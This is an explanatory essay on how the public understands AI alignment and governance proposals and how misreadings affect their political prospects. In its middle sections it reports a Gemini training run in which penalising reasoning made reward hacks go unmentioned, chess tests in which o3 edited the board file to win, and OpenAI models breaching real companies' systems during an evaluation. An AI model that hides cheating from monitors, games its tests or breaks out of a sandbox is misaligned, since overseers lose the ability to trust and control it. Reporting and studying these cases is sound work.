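# Public understanding of AI alignment and governance proposals, and its effect on their political prospects

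## What makes a proposal legible, and how public opinion reaches policy

Governments, companies and campaigners have put forward many proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Some concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and keep doing so as it grows more capable. Others concern governance, meaning the laws, standards and treaties that bind the people who build and use AI. Governance proposals often apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and some appear to depend on fine distinctions. A law that halts the training of frontier models until developers meet a safety condition differs greatly from a law that bans such models outright, though a headline writer might use the same word for both.

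The people who draft these proposals know the distinctions, but most voters see only a name and a sentence or two of description. The evidence on whether that difference in knowledge affects what becomes law comes partly from research on AI and partly from the longer record of genetically engineered food, vaccines and nuclear power.

### Terms

Legibility is how well a layperson can tell, from a proposal's name and short description, what it would do and why. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word differently, to mean simplifying and recording a society so that the state can read it.

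A distinction is key if losing it turns a proposal into a different one with different effects. For example, the distinction between a conditional pause and a ban is key. The exact deadline for reporting an incident usually isn't, because a bill that gives companies ten days has much the same effect as one that gives them fifteen.

Misreading a proposal means believing that it contains something its text does not. People can oppose a proposal without misreading it. For example, someone may know that a bill would let training resume after a safety test and still oppose it because they distrust the testers.

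Political viability is a proposal's chance of becoming law and of surviving with its main parts intact. Popularity is only one factor, since a bill that polls well can still die in committee or pass after amendments have removed its main provisions.

### A three-step test

The claim that poor legibility harms AI proposals contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The proposal depends on a key distinction.
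2. Laypeople lose that distinction when they read or hear about the proposal.
3. Losing it changes how many people support the proposal, or changes the law.

The public can widely misunderstand a proposal without affecting support for it or its content, as an invented example shows. Suppose a legislature is considering a Frontier AI Pause Act, under which no company may train a model above a certain size until an outside auditor confirms that its staff can shut the model down. Companies that pass the audit may continue. Without the audit clause the act would be a ban, and six in ten adults believe that it is one. But when pollsters explain the clause to a randomly chosen half of their respondents, support is 55% in both halves, and the legislators, whose staff have read the text, make no amendments.

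Misreading, where it has an effect, does not necessarily hurt the proposal. If a ban were more popular than an audited pause, mistaking the act for a ban would help it pass, though its supporters might be disappointed later when they found out what they had backed.

### Framing

Much of what researchers know about wording comes from work on framing, a term scholars have used in several conflicting ways. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) sorted the studies into two groups. Equivalency framing describes the same fact in different but logically equivalent words, such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment". Emphasis framing stresses one side of an issue over another, so people weigh different considerations when they form an opinion.

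The best-known equivalency experiment is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose A. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose A, although the outcomes were identical.

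Changing a single verb can also change poll results. Druckman reports that in the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

As an example of emphasis framing, Druckman cites work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault on government spending for the poor. People tended to support more spending when the question presented it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question mentioned higher taxes. The order of questions can also change answers. In one classic survey, only 36% of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in a communist country, which had made them think about fairness.

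Druckman reserves the equivalency label for wordings that really are equivalent; otherwise, the researchers have asked two different questions. In polls on AI, "pause" and "ban" are different policies, so a gap in support between them may mean that respondents understood the difference. Even a true framing effect is not in itself a sign of misreading, since Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had every relevant number and their choices still varied with the wording.

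In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic studies where people met competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. Opponents of a contested bill will nearly always present their own frame, so the small effect is probably the better guide to how much wording can help an AI proposal.

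### The deficit model

Explaining a proposal better may not increase support for it, because people can understand the evidence completely and still not act on it. Expecting support to follow from explanation resembles the deficit model, the view that people reject a technology because they lack facts and would accept it if informed. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a review by a committee of the National Academies, the main US scientific academies, describes the model as widely held, appealing and frequently wrong. The committee's main objection is that people do not decide on scientific information alone. They also weigh their values, and how they take in new information depends on what they already believe and whether they trust the source.

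Survey data fit the deficit model better than its reputation suggests. Allum and colleagues, in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), analysed 193 national surveys and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and a favourable general attitude to science. The correlation varied little between cultures but much more between fields of science and technology. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. These correlations cannot show whether knowledge produces approval, since people who already like science may learn more about it.

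Besley and Yeo (2026), in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, point out that the familiar evidence concerns textbook science knowledge, which is only weakly linked to pro-science attitudes. They see substantial evidence that information about risks and benefits, what other people do, or whether a source deserves trust can change beliefs and feelings, even when communication runs only from expert to audience.

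Knowing what a bill would do is more like knowing about risks and benefits than knowing textbook science, so explaining an AI proposal may still be useful despite the weakness of the deficit model. But that weakness means that correcting a misreading of a proposal may not win support for it, so a study that measures only whether misreadings were corrected can't be used to predict support.

### Easy issues, hard issues and quiet politics

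A public misreading of a proposal can change the law only if public opinion reaches lawmakers, and on many subjects it barely does. This depends partly on the kind of issue. *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (Carmines and Stimson, 1980) divides political issues into "easy" and "hard" ones. An easy issue is more symbolic than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. People respond to it instinctively. Carmines and Stimson found that voters who responded to easy issues were no more educated, informed or politically active than voters who did not vote on issues at all. Responding to a hard issue requires much more, including what they called in a later book an "appreciation of often subtle differences in policy options".

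By these criteria, a conditional rule for frontier models is a very hard issue, because it is technical, deals with means, and is new. But a hard issue can become an easy one. Cizmar (2011), in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, argues that no issue is easy by nature and that political discourse can make one easy, within limits. Her example is the gold standard. Whether the United States should coin silver as well as gold was a complicated question of monetary policy, yet in 1896 William Jennings Bryan told the Democratic convention that the gold standard would crucify mankind "upon a cross of gold". Indebted farmers knew which side they were on without studying monetary theory, and the dispute went on to realign the parties.

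The example suggests a risk for detailed proposals. Politicians make a hard issue easy by turning it into a question of ends and symbols, but a bill's conditions and exceptions are questions of means. A campaign could make an audited pause an easy issue, for or against, but the audit is the part most likely to be lost.

People with the relevant expertise tend to decide issues that stay hard. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that in all four, the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition. He attributes this to quiet politics, the politics of issues with low salience, which matter little to people compared with other issues. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Culpepper (2010) writes that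 "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Legislators and reporters defer to managers, who know the technical detail and sit on the committees that write the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, describes the Peters Committee, which met in the Netherlands in 1997 to draw up a voluntary code of corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but unions did not. Dutch firms then largely ignored its forty recommendations. The committee did protect what managers cared about most, their defences against hostile takeover, though scholars of corporate finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation.

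Public attention can break this pattern. After the energy company Enron collapsed, accounting firms' conflicts of interest became a public issue, and quiet lobbying lost much of its force. But business can still win when the public is paying attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper notes that Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax, which it had presented as fatal to small and medium-sized firms. He also reports that powerful Danish unions use quiet methods. Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen, introducing *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the journal issue in which that article appeared, stress that salience is socially constructed rather than inherent in a policy area.

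An illegible proposal may therefore pass while few people are watching. Legibility to the public hardly matters then, because the company lawyers, lobbyists and committee staff who read the text closely don't confuse a pause with a ban. The outcome depends on whether organised business objects. A disclosure rule that developers can accept has a fair chance. A rule that would cost them heavily lacks the public pressure needed to overcome their resistance, so its supporters have reason to draw attention to it, which exposes it to lay readers. California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill, had drawn a lot of public attention by the time the governor vetoed it in 2024. A law that passed quietly can face the same exposure later, so political viability has to include survival as well as adoption.

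### Dread, unfamiliarity and accidents

Once people pay attention to a technology, they may judge its danger differently from experts. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the evidence in *Perception of risk* (1987). Using what they called the psychometric approach, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of qualities, then used statistics to find which qualities went together. They found two clusters. "Dread risk" combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their harm.

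Laypeople's risk ratings depended more on these qualities, especially dread, than on expected deaths. Experts' ratings matched expected deaths more closely. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Laypeople do take deaths into account when they judge risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed a classic data set of Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff and found that expected mortality raised people's ratings of risk, as did catastrophic potential, immediacy and effects on future generations. Expected mortality did not raise their ratings of dread. The benefits people saw for themselves also affected how risky they judged a hazard to be. The contrast between a fearful public and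 a calculating expert is therefore too simple, but the finding that qualities other than the death toll matter a great deal still holds.

Slovic also argued that a train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous social effects if people take it as a signal of worse to come. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it brought the nuclear industry stricter regulation, higher costs and stronger public opposition.

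An AI accident could have a similar effect. Few people understand how frontier models work, and even a failure that did little direct harm might bring wide news coverage to rules that specialists had been drafting in committee. Many voters would then first hear of those rules by name and short description, when they were already alarmed.

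## What the proposals say: the distinctions they depend on

A close reading of a proposal can usually show whether it depends on a key distinction, but not how laypeople understand it. The lay readings suggested here are therefore hypotheses for surveys and experiments to test. Headlines help in forming these hypotheses, but a loosely worded headline doesn't prove that it misled anyone.

### A conditional prohibition or a permanent ban

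In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

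The prohibition is therefore limited in scope, because it leaves ordinary AI tools alone, and in time, because it ends once both conditions hold. A layperson who hears only "superintelligence ban" could miss either limit and mistake the proposal for a ban on all AI, including chatbots and medical software, or for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A permanent ban would lose the support of people who want superintelligence eventually but not yet. It would also remove a motive for companies to pay for safety research, which under a conditional prohibition helps them work towards being allowed to build superintelligence.

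Titles often omit the statement's conditions. The institute headed its own announcement with a "call for a prohibition on superintelligence", and an article on an online wiki is titled *Superintelligence ban*. The AI Safety Newsletter, which is sympathetic to the statement, called it a "Superintelligence Moratorium". A hostile article, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, describes an "outright prohibition" and a ban on research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, kept the time limit in his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. All of these pages quote the conditions further down. Supporters omit them from titles as readily as critics do, so the reason is probably lack of space more than hostility.

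The conditions are also vague. The signatories don't specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus, or how public buy-in would be measured. If a large minority of researchers stayed unconvinced, the prohibition could last for decades, so a reader who expects an indefinite ban may be roughly right. The text does distinguish a conditional ban from an indefinite one, but the difference is weaker in practice than it would be in a law that named an auditor and a test.

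Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has suggested a pause with a different kind of condition. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, but said that all the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed. A reader who misses those requirements might think Anthropic had offered to stop on its own, and might consider it hypocritical for continuing to train models. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the offer was "a genuine call to slow down".

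### Delaying a training run or delaying dangerous capabilities

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

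The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, and adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, the developers can use methods that were not ready in November. A layperson could easily conclude that dangerous AI would arrive a full six weeks later.

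The delay sets Anthropic back six weeks against its rivals but postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Amodei's stated purpose was better security and alignment, which Anthropic could achieve even if the capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But if people believe the delay has given everyone six more weeks, they may think voluntary action is working and see less need for a law.

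Anthropic has also committed not to use each model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that keeping this commitment throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This commitment has a larger effect than the six-week one, although the wait is shorter, because it recurs with every new model.

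Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. Häggström (2026) scorned the commitment as too small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop.

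People also used different words for the delay. StanislavKrym described pretraining as "paused" in a title, although in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The headline of an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), could suggest that something had gone wrong, but the story makes clear that no specific incident or concern led to the decision. Gangwar's headline, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), refers to the model, and only the text mentions pretraining.

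"Pacing", the word Amodei prefers, can be mistaken for slowing down now. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that governments could slow AI later if necessary. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) presented this as a request for a slowdown.

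One criticism the newsletter lists is that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. This is a strong objection to a request for a slowdown, but a weaker one to a request for international tools, which no company can build alone. The headline still had some basis, because some signatories did want to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying that "we must coordinate to slow down".

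AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more exactly, as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. By that definition, a training delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days is hardly pacing. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that even at the slower pace he wanted, "Progress will still seem fast".

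### Leaving a model's written reasoning unpunished

Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that detects the test and prints the expected result. If the plan appears in the reasoning, a monitor can catch it.

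Some developers avoid penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, though they can still penalise the cheating itself. They worry that penalising the reasoning would teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while continuing to take them.

Google found evidence of this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly reached the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training:

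- hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent;
- features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start, and the number of hacks then rose by 26%, as their telltale features did. At the start, 112 hacks would be silent and 888 would appear in the model's reasoning. By the end there would be 1,260 hacks, about 459 of them silent and 801 mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary alone would have seen a 61% improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

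This was one small run, and Google did not use it to produce a released model. But in a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop.

Penalising an AI for planning to cheat is different from penalising it for cheating, but a layperson who hears that a company does not punish the planning could reasonably think the company lax. If public pressure or a badly drafted rule made developers penalise incriminating reasoning, their models would look more honest but be harder to monitor. Similarly, a hospital that disciplined nurses for reporting near misses would soon receive fewer reports but probably have just as many near misses. Misreading the Statement on Superintelligence makes a restriction broader or longer than its signatories intended, whereas this misreading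 could make a safety measure reduce safety.

Leaving the reasoning alone preserves it as evidence but does not guarantee that it is honest. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because no test for it existed yet. Few voters have heard of this engineering practice, so any political effect of misreading it is still hypothetical.

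### Misconduct in a staged test or in use

Developers and outside researchers often put models in artificial situations to find out what they might do. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives results from the August 2025 version of the study. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

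*Time* had reported on an earlier version in February 2025 under the headline "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds". The article explained the set-up and put o1-preview's rate at 37%, close to the later figure. But the headline didn't mention chess, or that the researchers had chosen an opponent the models could not beat. A reader could take it to mean that AI systems cheat at a similar rate in everyday work.

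The study can't support that conclusion. The 88% rate comes from a game the model had no fair way to win, and few ordinary tasks are like that. The result still matters, even though researchers staged the test, because it showed that the models could find this kind of shortcut and would sometimes take it without being told to cheat.

In the summer of 2026, the distinction between test and use became less clear. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of real companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios describes the breach as an autonomous effort to score higher on the evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Gangwar, writing for a general technology audience, described models that "break out of their testing sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them.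 That alarming description was accurate in this case, because the models broke into real companies' systems during a staged test.

In the chess experiment the damage stayed inside the game, but in the cybersecurity evaluation it did not stay inside the test. People who have heard of both cases have to remember this difference, because they can't tell from the word "test" alone which kind they are reading about.

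Public understanding of this distinction affects support for mandatory testing, which Amodei includes in his proposed principles for legislation. If people mistake every bad test result for actual harm, companies will have a reason to run gentler tests or publish less. If people dismiss all such results as stunts, regulators may struggle to win support for acting on a real warning.

### "Safety" as preventing catastrophe or as policing content

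"AI safety" can mean preventing disasters, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developers' control. It can also mean stopping chatbots from producing offensive, biased or sexual material. Someone who knows the phrase mainly from arguments about what chatbots refuse to say could mistake an AI safety bill for a restriction on speech.

Developers don't cleanly separate AI safety from policing users. Google's safety report covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also harmful manipulation and the enforcement of rules against users' accounts. A layperson who thinks safety involves policing users is therefore partly right, but would be wrong to think it involves nothing else.

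Two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department still told the new centre to assess risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

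In both countries, officials removed "safety" from the name but kept tests for severe dangers. This is consistent with the word having become a political liability, but it is weak evidence that laypeople misunderstood the word. Officials chose the new names, and they may have wanted to announce different priorities as well as avoid confusion. The British announcement did both by ruling out work on bias in the same statement that introduced the new name.

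If the content-moderation reading prevails, a bill to test whether models can help people make weapons will draw opposition from people who fear censorship, and perhaps support from people who want stricter rules on speech. Both groups would misunderstand what the bill does. "Security" is an imperfect replacement because it fits stolen model weights, hackers and weapons better than it fits alignment, where the danger comes from the system itself and can exist without an enemy. A government that adopted the new word could keep its weapons tests and gradually neglect loss of control.

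### Using AI systems to do alignment research

Several AI companies hope to use AI to help solve the alignment problem. OpenAI set out an ambitious version in July 2023, when it announced a team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". This may sound circular to a layperson, because it seems to mean trusting an AI system to find out whether AI systems can be trusted.

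The plan depends on the distinction between using AI to do research that people check and trusting AI to certify its own safety. Suppose a model suggests a new way to train other models not to deceive. Researchers can try the method on a small model, measure how often that model deceives before and after, and reject the method if it fails. They can also give the work to an older model that they have studied for longer than the one they are trying to align, and decide for themselves whether to release anything.

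The checks work best when success is easy to measure. When an AI system produces a long theoretical argument that a much more capable successor will be safe, people may be unable to tell whether the argument is subtly wrong. They could then accept its mistakes, or distrust so much of the system's work that it saves them hardly any effort.

Experts share some of this doubt. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Even with those plans, he does not believe that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Laypeople who doubt that humans can check the AI's work are raising a serious objection, though those who think the AI will grade itself have misread the proposal.

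Anthropic's 14-day waiting period depends on a related distinction. It covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so the company can use a new model for safety research from the first day. Someone who thought Anthropic had promised to keep new models out of all AI research would see this as a broken promise. Even experts may find the two kinds of research hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more closely can also make it more useful.

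### Proposals that need no fine distinction

Many AI policy proposals are much easier to explain than these. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to their frontier models. Most people can understand that from the words "incident reporting", and they know of similar rules for aircraft and medicines. Lawmakers still have to define a serious incident and decide whether an evaluation that breaches a real company's systems counts. Those details affect how well the law works, but voters don't need to know them to understand roughly what it is for.

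Whistleblower protection is just as easy to understand. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from retaliating against workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. A layperson might not know which disclosures qualify, but could hardly mistake the bill for one with the opposite effect.

Amodei also proposes that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access who would check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described. The term is less familiar, but "independent inspectors inside AI companies" describes them accurately enough. Lifland, who thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, supports both the evaluators and the disclosure of incidents. These measures can therefore attract people who disagree about whether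 to pause AI development, which may help their political prospects more than being easy to understand does.

Simple measures cannot always replace subtle ones. Incident reporting helps a government learn what has gone wrong, and whistleblower protection helps it learn what a company is hiding, but neither stops a company from training a dangerous model. Proposals to restrict development tend to need conditions that a short name leaves out. Some bills combine both kinds of measure. California's Senate Bill 1047, for example, included both whistleblower protection and a size threshold for the models it covered.

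A good name is easier to find for some of the six harder cases than for others. The word "until" can express a condition, and "staged" can indicate a test. Other names are accurate but leave out the fact that readers most need. "Six-week training delay" correctly describes what Anthropic did, but it leaves out that this may delay dangerous capabilities by only days.

| Proposal or practice | Key distinction | Does a short accurate name exist? |
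|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition until conditions hold, or permanent ban | Yes: "no superintelligence until it's safe and the public agrees" |
| Tests of model misconduct | Behaviour in an artificial situation, or harm in use | Yes: "staged test", provided that nothing outside the test suffers harm |
| AI safety rules and institutes | Preventing catastrophe, or moderating content | Yes: "AI disaster prevention"; "AI security" is shorter but fits loss of control less well |
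| Anthropic's training delay | Later training run, or later arrival of dangerous capabilities | Partly: "training delay" is accurate but gives no idea of the effect |
| AI systems doing alignment research | Work that people check, or AI vouching for itself | Partly: "human-checked AI safety research", which is accurate only if people can really check it |
| Leaving written reasoning unpunished | Penalising the cheating, or penalising the written plan to cheat | No: the practice sounds lax until someone explains why a penalty would hide the evidence |

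## Surveys of understanding: what laypeople misread

A test of understanding asks people factual questions about a proposal rather than whether they like it. For a bill proposing a conditional pause on AI training, a pollster could read out the bill's name and a one-sentence summary, then ask whether a company could ever resume training under it. The share answering "no" would directly measure how many people mistook the pause for a ban.

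No published survey appears to have asked the public that kind of question about an AI bill, or what "alignment", "pause" or "frontier model" means. The evidence that laypeople miss key distinctions in AI proposals is therefore indirect, and comes from tests of what people know about AI in general and from surveys on genetically engineered food, vaccines and nuclear power.

### Pollsters explain the terms instead of testing them

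In September 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 1,136 voters whether they supported or opposed California's Senate Bill 1047. Before asking, it told them that the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks, add reasonable safeguards against catastrophic harm, and answer to the state's attorney general if they failed to do so. The answers show what voters thought of that description, but not how they would have reacted to the bill's name or a headline about it.

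The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a similar survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in autumn 2025. Respondents read brief descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before giving their views. This is a sensible way to measure opinion because it gives everyone the same idea of the subject, but it removes the confusion that a test of understanding would measure.

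The LessWrong forum post *Meta alignment education* describes a more direct approach. Its author asked a few acquaintances what they would take "utility function" to mean in a sentence about an AI that doesn't care about humans. This is the right kind of question, but the respondents were few and had more education than the average American, so their answers can't represent the public's.

Confusion about alignment isn't limited to laypeople. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) includes alignment among the subjects that people often get wrong in scientific and policy debates, and argues that the wording of publishers' AI policies can blur important distinctions. But the argument is conceptual, and Lin doesn't estimate how many people are confused.

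### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early test of what Americans count as AI. It appears in *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They randomly gave each of 2,000 respondents one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") without defining it, and asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Of those given "artificial intelligence", 63% selected virtual assistants and 56% selected driverless cars. Fewer than half selected Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

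An unticked box doesn't always mean "no", though. Of the respondents given "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% social robots, even though both items contain the word "robots". GovAI reports in an appendix that inattentive respondents, identified by how long they took over the survey, ticked fewer boxes. If about a third of people can miss an item that easy, a modest share of wrong answers in an online survey is weak evidence of a false belief.

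The test is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have since changed what people associate with AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, while 8% mentioned robots and science fiction.

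This makes it more plausible that some people would take a "superintelligence ban" for a ban on chatbots. It doesn't show that they do, because someone can think of ChatGPT first and still understand that a bill concerns something more powerful.

People's answers may also depend on which effects of AI they have in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes an October 2025 survey of 500 US adults. Half agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

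Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviews can't establish that, because they took place after people had answered, and someone who already disliked AI had a reason to bring up job losses when asked to explain. But they do suggest that people answering the same question were judging different things. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* similarly warns readers of polls that AI is "a varied and shifting concept".

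### How people think chatbots work

The most useful test of factual knowledge is an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the published data. Respondents chose from a short list of answers, so some who didn't know would have guessed correctly.

A standard correction for guessing assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. If a question has *m* possible answers and a share *p* of respondents choose the right one, the share who really know it is (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*). The last column of the table applies this formula, assuming four possible answers to each question.

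| Question | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Estimated share who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games, or control robots: 5% each | 81% |
| How does AI learn to write? | By reading huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules: 33% | 19% |
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Guessing the next words from patterns: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45% | 4% |
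| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up: 51% | The AI creates images in its mind: 21% | 35% |

The 4% estimate is probably too low. People did not guess at random on that question, since 45% chose the database and only 6% chose a human writing each answer in the background. If a plausible wrong answer attracted most of the people who didn't know, few of them guessed correctly, and the real figure is closer to 28%.

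The scoring of that question is also open to dispute. Many chatbots can search the web, so "looking up" an answer is sometimes partly right. "Guessing the next words" can also mislead, and Lin includes next-token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word) among the six misconceptions.

The wrong answers about learning matter more for alignment. A third of respondents thought that programmers write an AI system's rules. If they did, they could simply write in the right aims, and any misbehaviour would come from bad instructions, so alignment would hardly look like a research problem. Choosing not to penalise a model for its written reasoning would make even less sense to these respondents, because that choice matters only if developers shape a model by rewarding and penalising what it does.

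Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a University of Wisconsin survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2025 they asked 2,519 US adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed at least somewhat and 33% disagreed. The statement is ambiguous, since a chatbot usually waits for a request. Still, people who believe it literally would find it hard to see how an AI system could pursue an aim that nobody had given it.

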